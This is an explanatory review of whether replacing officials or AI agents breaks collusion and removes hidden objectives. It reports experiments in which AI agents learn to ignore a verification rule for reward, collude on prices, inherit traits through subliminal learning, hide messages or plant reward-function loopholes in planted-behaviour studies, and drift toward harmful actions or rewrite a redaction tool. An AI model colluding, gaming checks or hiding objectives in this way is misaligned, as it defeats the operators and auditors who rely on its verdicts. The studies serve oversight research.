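In *Strengthening State Capacity*, Aneja and Xu (2024) tested whether ending political dismissals improves public services, using American post offices between 1875 and 1905. New administrations had routinely replaced postal workers with their own supporters. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive exams and curbed political dismissals, first in the larger post offices and later in smaller ones. Aneja and Xu could therefore compare offices that were already under the new rules with offices that were not yet covered.

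Staff turnover fell in the reformed offices, which also made fewer delivery errors, spent less per item, and handled more mail per carrier. The reform also changed how post offices hired people, so longer service may not explain the whole improvement. The replacement for a departing postal worker was usually a political supporter new to the job. An experienced postal worker from another town would already have known how to sort mail, though they would have needed to learn the local streets.

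India's senior administrators more closely resemble rotated staff, because they keep their careers when they move. State politicians cannot easily dismiss them but can transfer them to more or less important posts. Iyer and Mani's *Traveling Agents* (2012) shows from career records that politicians use these transfers to control administrators. Transfers became more frequent when a state had a new chief minister. More skilled administrators faced fewer political transfers, but administrators could also get important posts by sharing a caste with the ruling party's main supporters.

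Some officers therefore had less reason to become experts, since they could succeed through political ties instead. This problem arises because a politician chooses who moves, when and where, and frequent moves alone would not cause it. If a published schedule set the timing of moves, a minister could not shorten the posting of an administrator who refused a favour, although he might still influence where she went next.

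### Planned moves in development projects

International organisations also rotate staff, for reasons similar to those for rotating bank supervisors. Heinzel and Tobin's *Managing Turnover* finds that 45 of 54 major international development organisations refer to rotation or staff mobility in public documents. Under the World Bank's "3-5-7 rule", staff stay in an assignment for at least three years and should look for another by the fifth. After seven years, managers actively help them move.

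A project's leader deals with the borrowing government and oversees spending, so a successor has a lot to learn. Heinzel and Tobin cite earlier studies by Denizer and colleagues (2013) and Bulman and colleagues (2017), which found that World Bank and Asian Development Bank projects tended to have worse results when their leaders changed. Their own 2025 research found that unexpected departures of project leaders at the World Bank were associated with poorer procurement and more complaints to the Inspection Panel, which hears from people whom projects may have harmed. Part of the pattern may arise because leaders leave projects that are already in trouble, just as early changes of American audit partners tended to accompany problems with the audit.

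Heinzel and Tobin argue that planned moves do less damage than unplanned ones, because the organisation can prepare a successor and the departing leader can write down what she knows. They also expect a good handover and a successor with experience in similar countries to help. They have designed a survey experiment with World Bank staff to test these ideas. Until there are results, the claim that planning prevents most of the damage from rotation is plausible but unproven.

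### What carries over to scheduled rotation

Rotation, political dismissal and term limits all put a new person in a post, but they differ in almost everything else that affects behaviour.

| | Scheduled rotation | Political dismissal | Term limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leaves | Usually one person at a time | Often many people at once | One elected leader |
| When | On a date set in advance | After a change of power, or at a politician's choice | On a date set in advance |
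| What the person does next | Takes another post in the same organisation | Looks for other work | Usually leaves elected office |
| Who chooses the successor | The organisation, normally for competence | The new rulers, often for loyalty | Voters |
| Examples | Loan officers in Argentina and India | Staff in Brazilian schools | Second-term mayors in Brazil |

The higher corruption that Ferraz and Finan found among second-term mayors is weak evidence of how rotated officials behave, because few of those mayors had another election to worry about. Only 12% of them won the mayoralty again in 2008, when they could next run, and only 9% ran for higher office. A customs officer who moves to another border post still has a manager, and she could lose her salary or her chance of promotion if her successor exposes her. The result is stronger evidence where an organisation cannot hold people responsible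 for what they did in an earlier post, as seems to have been true of the Indian bank.

Toral's findings apply in part to rotation. A rotated official can lose authority during her last weeks, but she has much less reason to sabotage her successor. The Brazilian school results support the claim that replacing experienced staff can harm a service. The size of the effects, though, reflects sudden, widespread replacement in which politics may have influenced who got the jobs. An organisation that rotated all its staff on one day would reproduce some of those conditions, even if it chose every successor for competence.

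The post office results are evidence against dismissing workers for political reasons, but they do not show that postal workers should stay in one place. Iyer and Mani's results are more relevant to designing a rotation system because they show what can happen when the person who controls transfers also wants favours from those who move. The evidence on World Bank projects is the closest to scheduled rotation, but the earlier studies looked at changes of leader in general, and the 2025 research looked at unexpected changes.

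### Costs that depend on a career or savings

Olson's short-lived ruler seizes the mill because he can enjoy the proceeds after he loses power, just as a corrupt official collects bribes to live on later. Neither would have this reason to hurry if he could keep nothing after leaving. Restraints on an official whose term is ending often rely on personal interests too, such as a mayor's wish to be re-elected or to stay out of prison.

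An AI agent that approves payments has no retirement to save for and no later career to protect. Removing it does not threaten it with poverty or disgrace, but neither hope of a better post nor fear of a later trial gives it a reason to behave well. It might still take what it could before leaving if the money would serve a goal that outlasted it, as a ruler might steal to enrich his heirs. Olson's argument cannot settle whether AI models act differently when they expect to be replaced, so this needs to be tested experimentally.

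Other effects of a short horizon do not depend on personal gain. Suppose the company rates the approving agent each quarter by how many invoices it clears, but most mistaken payments are discovered six months later. If the company adjusts the agent's behaviour to improve that rating, it will encourage hasty approvals, even if the agent has no wish to get rich and doesn't know when it will leave. A person in the post would face the same pressure, and the remedy for both is to wait for the results before judging the work and to trace each mistake to whoever made it.

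Expertise is lost whenever the holder of a post is replaced and knows something that the successor does not. A headmaster may know which teacher needs help, and an approving agent's memory may record that one supplier always sends corrected invoices a week late. A successor that inherits the memory keeps that knowledge, but not what nobody recorded, such as the habits that other agents and human staff developed around the old model's mistakes. The staff and other agents will also have to learn how the new model behaves, just as the World Bank's borrowers have to get to know a new project leader.

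## What happens when a colluding AI agent is replaced

An operator that replaces one of two colluding agents relies on the new agent not to continue the collusion. Evidence about human officials cannot settle whether an AI agent would continue it. Researchers have begun to test this directly by letting pairs of agents start colluding and then replacing one of them.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

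Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers.

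Agents built on one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. This similarity can break up collusion as well as support it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and often different developers, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

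An operator that decided which agents to replace by reading their messages alone would remove some harmless agents and keep some harmful ones. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), six agents had to divide up software tasks for the good of the whole team. Giving two of them a private channel increased the signs of collusion in the messages of four of the six models tested. Yet agents built on Kimi K2 often planned to favour each other and then chose actions that did not. Pairs built on GPT-4.1-mini gained at the others' expense, though their messages showed little sign of collusion.

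### How two checkers stop checking

The main experiments on replacement use a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in 2026, in which two agents check each other's work. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug. The agents then exchange brief messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. A rule allows an agent to accept only after it has received the complete log of what its partner did. A log runs to thousands of characters, which is far too long to fit in the messages, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time, even if the work is right.

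The reward works against the rule. An agent earns 10 points whenever its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on an agent that has no log to read. If the partner is right with probability p, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The model studied got about 87% of its tasks right, so accepting blindly would earn an average of 8.7 points, while rejecting, as the rule requires, would earn 1.3. This gap widens as the agents get better at their tasks.

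In the first episode of Luo and colleagues' runs, no agent accepted work without the log. The notes that agents wrote to themselves after each episode changed this. An agent would reject work, learn that it had been fine, and write that it should not insist on the log next time. After the sixth episode, both agents accepted in 97.5% of episodes. In about a tenth of all verdicts, agents approved faulty work, which the rule was meant to prevent.

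Unlike in bribery or price-fixing, an agent here gains from accepting sound work no matter who did it, and needs no loyalty in return. The repeated-game condition, which concerns what a partner can do later, therefore hardly applies, so replacing the partner doesn't change the agent's main reason for accepting the work.

### Replacing one of the pair

In *Sticky Collusion*, Joshua Cahyono let pairs of agents play this game until both had accepted in two episodes, which he counted as collusion having formed. He saved everything each agent had seen, then resumed from that point many times, changing one thing each time. Every comparison starts from the same pair with the same history, so how a particular pair began colluding cannot explain the differences. He used three small models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, with 15 saved histories for each, and ran 1,325 runs in total. None of the pairs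 that went without rewards colluded.

To replace an agent, Cahyono usually wiped its memory. The replacement had the same weights, instructions and name as its predecessor, but remembered nothing. The partner kept its whole memory, and neither agent learned of the change.

| After one agent's replacement | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped: remaining colluder accepts unverified work | 73% of verdicts | 99% | 56% |
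| Reward stopped: newcomer accepts unverified work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continuing: collusion re-forms within five episodes | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Same, but with both agents replaced | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Once the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion because the newcomer always rejected, but it did not end the remaining agent's habit of accepting. In two models, the newcomer's example made colluders accept somewhat less often than they had beside their old partners, when GPT-6-Luna colluders accepted 88% of the time and Gemini colluders 100%. Telling GPT-6-Luna colluders that they had a new partner with no memory of earlier episodes made no difference. They still accepted 73% of the time, and none of the 146 reasons they gave for their verdicts mentioned the change.

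While the reward continued, the newcomer rejected at first and then learned from its points to accept, as its predecessor had. In GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, collusion returned faster than it developed between two fresh agents, mainly because one agent was already accepting. Gemini was the only model in which a colluding partner clearly made the newcomer itself more willing to accept. Fresh DeepSeek pairs started colluding so quickly that a pair with one experienced agent could hardly have started sooner.

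Cahyono also brought in newcomers built on a different developer's model, though only while the reward continued. Collusion re-formed in 69 of these 90 runs, whereas it formed in 38 of 90 runs with the same mix of models but two fresh agents. Whether collusion re-formed depended largely on the newcomer's model. A DeepSeek newcomer joined a GPT-6-Luna colluder in 12 of 15 runs, but a Gemini newcomer did so in only 6.

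Models differ widely in how readily they collude. Luo and colleagues scored ten released models on the same ten sequences of tasks, using runs that Shi, Zhang and Yang had published. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on the tasks, colluded in 82%. A newer version can also collude more than the one it replaces. Qwen3.6-27B colluded in 68% of episodes, while Qwen3.8-27B, from the same family and of the same size, colluded in 83%.

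Cahyono tested three small, fast models and studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start colluding might stop more easily. A trial with GPT-6-Luna on database searches, using just five histories, gave similar results while the reward was off: the remaining colluder accepted in half of its verdicts and the newcomer in none. With the reward on, collusion re-formed in 3 of 10 runs with one agent replaced and 1 of 5 with both replaced, but these are too few runs to compare the two conditions.

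### Where the habit is stored

When the reward stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every run. Partial wipes were much less reliable. The table shows the share of episodes in which both agents accepted after the reward stopped without notice.

| What Cahyono removed from both memories | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
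| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The private notes mattered little here, although Luo and colleagues found that such notes usually came before an agent's first unverified acceptance. The notes may help start the habit, which the rest of the record can then sustain. With Gemini, removing past messages cut collusion to 22% in pairs that had drifted into it, but left it at 96% in pairs that had openly agreed to accept each other's work. Those that had agreed openly had probably restated the agreement elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

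An operator editing a memory file would therefore have trouble knowing which entries to delete. Deleting the messages was enough for GPT-6-Luna, but only a full wipe worked for DeepSeek. Letting memories expire may be simpler. In a small trial with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let agents remember only their five most recent episodes after the reward stopped. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and by the fifth episode neither agent accepted anything. After ten episodes, pairs with full memories were still colluding 72% of the time.

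Each agent in these experiments had a private memory, but records can also be stored outside any one agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared message board in July 2026.

An ordinary upgrade changes a model's weights and normally keeps its memory. Cahyono's replacements were close to the reverse, and even his newcomers from other developers started with empty memories. The experiments therefore don't show what a new model does when it reads a colluder's old files. The partial wipes give some reason for concern, because they show that a model may need little of the record to continue colluding. But the old files contain the predecessor's reasons as well as its verdicts, and a different model might find those reasons unconvincing.

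The habit was also narrower than the word "collusion" may suggest. The agents had stopped applying one rule, but they did not lie for each other. In a further trial, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna colluders whether they had received their partner's complete log. The partner would lose 10 points if they answered truthfully, yet all 60 answers were truthful. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases. Two agents knowingly covering up fraud in a payments office might respond to replacement quite differently.

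### Changing the incentive, the rule or the weights

Stopping the reward that had started the collusion worked poorly as a remedy. When Cahyono told the agents at the start of each episode that rewards were no longer paid, pairs still colluded in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini. When Cahyono took records from before the collusion began, which were full of rejections, and changed the rule to allow acceptance on the basis of a summary, the agents accepted almost at once, so the continued collusion was not simple repetition of past behaviour.

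A penalty did no better. Cahyono deducted 10 points for every acceptance without the log, which was as much as an agent could gain by being right, so accepting could never score higher than rejecting. When the deduction wasn't explained, collusion continued in 66% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 98% with Gemini. Adding an audit message that named the violation cut these rates to 19%, 82% and 86%. The agents had four episodes to respond, so a longer trial might have shown a larger effect.

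Repairing the channel worked immediately, and nobody had to identify a colluder first. Cahyono told the agents that the character limit no longer applied, so they could send complete logs, and he planted faults in one agent's work. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, about as rarely as fresh agents did. The equivalent in the payments office might be an auditing agent that has to inspect supplier contracts it has no permission to open. A replacement agent would also lack permission, but granting it might solve the problem.

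The remedy is this clear only because the game had a rule that no agent could follow and still accept. Cahyono acknowledges that the cause may be harder to find in other settings. When sellers collude to keep prices high, the cause is the profit, so there is no broken channel to repair.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the weights by giving Qwen3.6-27B additional training that rewarded verdicts for their supporting evidence, regardless of whether an unsupported guess turned out to be right. On new sequences of tasks, collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, and the model did its own tasks about as well as before. It still accepted work when the complete log arrived, so it had not merely learned to reject work.

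The researchers then paired a retrained agent with an untrained one. The retrained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. Its partner's rate was almost unchanged, at 69%. As in Cahyono's experiments, one agent that kept to the rule could stop the pair from colluding without changing its partner's behavior. Unlike Cahyono's newcomers, the retrained agent kept to the rule while the reward continued. This is encouraging for an operator that can choose a newcomer with the right training. However, Luo and colleagues trained the agent on this same game and started both agents fresh, so it never had to join an established colluder.

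### Pricing algorithms that cannot collude with strangers

Replacement works much better against an older kind of agent, the Q-learning program. Such a program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price in each situation, tries prices at random, and updates the table with the results. Two of these programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. After one cuts its price, the other cuts too, and both then raise their prices again.

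In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained many pairs of programs separately and then matched programs from different pairs. They measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the most the two sellers could earn together. The original pairs scored between 0.70 and 0.87. Programs that had stopped learning scored roughly 0 with a new partner in an otherwise identical market, and stayed there however long they played.

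The programs had fitted their behaviour too closely to the partner they trained with. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but defend it with different sequences of price cuts and recoveries. When a program from one pair met a program from the other, each misread the other's moves. Cahyono's colluders had learned to treat a summary as good enough evidence, a simpler rule that applies to any partner.

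Eschenbaum and colleagues also found ways collusion could survive a change of partner. When programs could see only their own last price, they had to learn simpler strategies, and whatever collusion they achieved carried over to new partners. Programs that could keep learning also returned to fairly high profits with a new partner, but only after a very long time. Their original training had taken over two million rounds on average, which is more than 220 years at one price an hour.

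That delay may not last, because more advanced algorithms can sometimes learn collusive prices much faster (*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, 2026). Q-learning may also be a poor model of real markets, since *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms widely use it to set prices.

In a small pricing trial using GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono tested what happens when colluding sellers are replaced. Three of five markets became collusive. When he left both sellers in place, prices stayed in the collusive range for all 30 periods he observed. Prices were in that range in 9 of 30 periods after he replaced one seller, and in 1 of 30 after he replaced both. But the new sellers started with prices above even the monopoly price, so replacement ended the collusion without giving buyers a better deal. Cahyono considers the trial unusable because he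 can't tell what replacing a colluder achieves unless the new sellers compete by default.

### Which differences weaken collusion

Keppo and colleagues tested which kinds of mismatch between sellers keep prices down, though they did not replace sellers partway through a game. Most sellers ran on a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

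| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents, alike | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents, alike | 36% |
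| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Collusion was weaker when the sellers had different goals or information, or when they used unrelated kinds of algorithm. When a Q-learning program was paired with a language model, the program's prices fluctuated in a way the language model could not influence, and the language model eventually cut its own price to compete. A difference in size between two language models hardly weakened collusion. The larger model held its price steady and the smaller one learned to follow, although this took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two large models.

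Replacing an agent with a bigger or smaller member of the same family would therefore delay collusion more than prevent it. Both models in this comparison came from one family, so it is weak evidence about a replacement from another developer. An operator can create some of the more useful differences without replacing anything. In the payments office, it could hide from the approving agent which invoices the auditor has queried, making it harder for the approver to learn what the auditor lets through.

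The effects were weaker in a more capable model. With GPT-5-mini, which Keppo and colleagues ran five times per condition, two patient sellers priced 57% above the competitive level. Making one of them short-sighted reduced this only to 36%, and hiding past prices from one of them reduced it to 42%. A brief instruction not to collude lowered two patient sellers' prices much further, to 29% below the competitive level. Firms that profit from high prices have little reason to add such an instruction, but a company that wants its own agents to check each other does have a reason to. It should not rely on the instruction alone, because the agents in the mutual-checking game were given a clear rule and still learned to ignore it.

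### How alike different developers' models are

Idowu and colleagues' proposal to mix models from different developers has some experimental support. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions with several equally good answers and measured how often two models picked the same answer without communicating. Models from the same family matched noticeably more often than models in a mixed group.

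However, mixed groups were far from independent. Language models often coordinated as well as people did, or better, though they did worse when the obvious choice depended on culture. Asking them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised mixed groups to the human level or above. Different developers' models may therefore find the same unspoken arrangement if something makes it stand out, such as a round number or a competitor's listed price.

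Similar models can also let bad payments through without colluding. If the approving agent and the auditing agent misread the same invoices, the audit will miss those mistakes. Several studies have found that models from different developers make overlapping errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a connection between them. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

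*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, whereas it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have correlation c, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2c)/3 of the variance of one forecaster's error. Averaging therefore removes only 15% of that variance when c is 0.77, the average for the three models, compared with 53% when c is 0.2.

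Models' confidence is not much help in telling shared errors from correct answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is too small to say how common this is.

The developer's name is thus a rough guide to how differently a replacement will behave. An operator could measure the difference instead. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They compressed pairs of answers to the same prompt, as a computer compresses a file, because two answers with a similar structure take up less space compressed together than apart. They then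 removed the part of the result that came only from the answers' length and mix of characters, which they estimated by shuffling the text.

On all ten sets of test questions, models that differed more on this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answer, even among equally capable models whose open-ended answers were equally similar in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. An operator could run the same comparison on a possible successor before installing it, because it requires only the models' answers to ordinary prompts. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether the measure also predicts which agents will fail together when they use tools and work over many steps.

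## Would replacement remove a hidden objective?

The agents in these experiments learned to collude while running, so a fresh agent could start without the habit. A hidden objective may predate deployment. Training may have fixed it in the weights, or an earlier model may have passed it on while helping to make the current one. The agent may instead have picked it up during deployment, from its memory, instructions or tools.

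Suppose the approving agent in the payments office quietly favours one supplier. Its training data may have included praise for that supplier, or its memory may contain a note that the supplier's invoices never need checking. It may also have learned the preference from the output of an older model that had it. The payments would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. In the table, a restart means ending the agent's session and starting a new one with the same weights, instructions and saved files.

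| Origin of the objective | Restart | Memory wipe | New version, same developer | Different developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stays | Stays | Goes only if the training that caused it has changed | Probably goes, but the newcomer may have an objective of its own |
| Deployment | Stays if the agent saved it | Goes, unless instructions or tools also hold it | Stays if the new model reads the old files and follows them | Same as for a new version |
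| An earlier model | Stays | Stays | May pass to the new version too | Probably goes, unless the newcomer also learned from that model's output |

### Objectives present from the first day

Rotation works best against problems that grow with tenure, such as the trust between a customs officer and a trader. An objective in a model's weights doesn't grow with time in deployment, because the weights stay fixed. A model with such an objective resembles Ana Montes, who was already a Cuban spy when she started her job.

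Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each month of picking up a harmful habit through its interactions. After a year, the chance that it has the habit is 22%, but if the operator brings in a fresh agent every quarter, the chance that the current agent has it never exceeds 6%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that training has given a model a hidden objective. That chance is the same on the first day as after a year. If the operator installs four versions in a row that either all have the objective or all lack it, the chance remains 5% throughout.

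If the four models' flaws were independent, a flawed model would still be in use for 5% of the year on average, but the chance that at least one of the four is flawed would be 19%. Rotation would then help if the objective takes many months to achieve, since each model is in use for only three, but it would make things worse if a single fraudulent payment is enough, because more models get the opportunity. Rotation therefore removes a hidden objective only if the successor's makers trained it differently, and even then the successor may have a different hidden objective.

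### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every trace of an old model's objective from a new model's training data may not prevent the new model from acquiring it. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one model can acquire another's traits by training on the other's output, even when that output has nothing to do with those traits. They call this subliminal learning.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers start with two copies of one model. They give the first copy, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer that refers to the trait. They then train the second copy, the student, on the remaining numbers and ask it for its favourite animal. They also train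 a control student on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

In the replication, each teacher produced 30,000 answers and each student learned from 10,000 of them. When the teacher had a preference for Donald Trump, a student built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. Looking at the numbers would not have revealed the cause. A statistical classifier could tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control teacher's barely better than by guessing. Cloud and colleagues also studied transfer through code and written reasoning, and tested a tendency towards harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

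*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the effect to occur in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the student and teacher had to share a base model or behave alike. A mathematical result helps explain why. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the objective that shaped the teacher. This guarantee does not cover models with different starting weights. The paper also cites work in which ordinary language, unlike number lists, carried a trait between different architectures, so a different base model offers only partial protection.

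Later experiments found that the effect is fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In one test, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized set of added weights, but only to 10.3% with a very large one. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

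If developers train all the weights of their main models, accidental inheritance may be less common than the first results suggested. But Nief and colleagues could study only open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not publish how its training service works.

### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives a series of replacements. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a second copy on numbers the first had generated, a third on numbers from the second, and so on for ten generations. The original owl-trained models mentioned owls in every answer. The share fell to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth, whereas the unmodified model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The first replacement reduced the share more than the next nine combined.

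An ordinary test could have missed the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions used during training, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still shifted in the direction of the original teachers on every question. The researchers then took the internal difference between a tenth-generation model and the untouched model and added it to the untouched model, which began mentioning owls in 19% of its answers, even without those instructions.

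Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because those teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. A chain whose teacher produced few usable numbers passed nothing on. Every generation also started from the same base model. That is no longer true when a developer builds a new base model, but a customer cannot tell from a version number whether this has happened. Testing a successor only for its predecessor's known trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up a related trait.

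### How much of a new model an old one makes

Models now have many opportunities to influence their successors. Vo and colleagues list several ways one model's output reaches another's training: developers use models to generate training text at scale, refine models on the models' own answers, and collect web pages that increasingly contain AI-written text.

Models also do much of the engineering. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from almost none in February, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. Claude at least collaborated on about 90% of the work.

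The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic reached these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and had Claude investigate how staff and models carried them out. A separate Claude model then judged how automated each task was. No measured part of the work was fully autonomous. The figures are a useful rough indication, but they rely on Claude's judgement of Claude's role and don't measure how much training data Claude writes.

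Outside checks have not filled the gap. METR's evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Subliminal learning does not require intent, but a model in this position could also pass on an objective deliberately. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models to hide messages about AI welfare in their output whenever the models believed they were writing training data. They trained others to leave loopholes when writing reward functions, the code that scores a model during training. Because the researchers planted these behaviours, they are not evidence that Claude or any other working model does such things, but they show what an inspector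 of model-written data and code would have to look for.

Anthropic monitors its agents, about 30,000 of which were doing research and engineering work in August. IT之家 reports that the company's live monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion actions that month. A second system flagged around 100,000 records a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. Such monitoring should catch obviously dangerous actions more easily than a slight bias in training data, where each example may look harmless.

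### Agents that drift as their memory grows

An agent can also change during deployment while its weights stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save lessons from harmless tasks and consult the most relevant ones later. All seven models they tested carried out more harmful requests once they had this memory.

Zhao and colleagues ruled out the extra text as the cause by removing the lessons and lengthening the instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful web-browsing requests that agents carried out.

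| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

Zhao and colleagues found that the lessons, which described how to get things done, made agents more inclined to act when they should have refused. The problem got worse when agents consulted more lessons at once, and it showed no sign of fading over time. Memories of refusing harmful requests helped, but agents with those memories also refused more harmless requests.

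A tendency to act too readily is not yet a hidden objective, since the agents had no secret goal and an operator could read the lessons in their files. But the drift grows the longer an agent is in use, so periodic replacement could help if the operator also wipes the files. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) supports this for one kind of memory system, since agents that behaved unsafely with a memory never did so without one.

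A memory wipe may leave part of the problem in place. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The changed assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while unchanged versions failed none. The researchers had searched for tests that would separate the two, so this gap overstates the effect of the changes. Across all the tests tried in the search, the changed assistants failed 32% and the unchanged versions failed 24%.

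In the 720 final tests, assistants that had rewritten their tools failed 56% of the time, compared with 39% for those that had rewritten their instructions and 37% for those that had changed their memory procedures. One assistant took a tool that had always removed sensitive details and rewrote it to remove them only on request. If an operator wiped the memory and installed a new model, the new model would inherit that tool and might never inspect it.

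### Taking over someone else's history

Cahyono's replacement experiments did not show what a new model does when it reads a colluding model's records. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar handover. Agents managed a hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news pressed them to cut emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gave in to the pressure over 30 rounds. The newer models followed their instructions almost perfectly when they managed the fund from the beginning.

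The newer models then took over GPT-4o-mini's run, with its whole history in front of them. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually moved further from the assigned goal after taking over. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they answer seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to it consistently. Switching to another developer's model therefore did not by itself keep the run on its assigned goal, since the Qwen, Gemini and Claude models all came from different developers than GPT-4o-mini.

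In another test, GPT-4o-mini had to favour low-emission companies for a time and then go back to maximising profit, but it failed to switch back. Most of the models that took over from it put new money into profitable companies but kept the old shares. Similarly, a new approving agent might judge each new invoice properly but leave a bad supplier on the approved list because its predecessor put it there.

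Menon and colleagues also changed the goal while keeping the same model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the goal in their own history, despite the new instructions. The results varied between runs and differed in a second setting, a hospital emergency room. The successors read the full record as a continuous conversation, which may influence a model more than a short file of notes.

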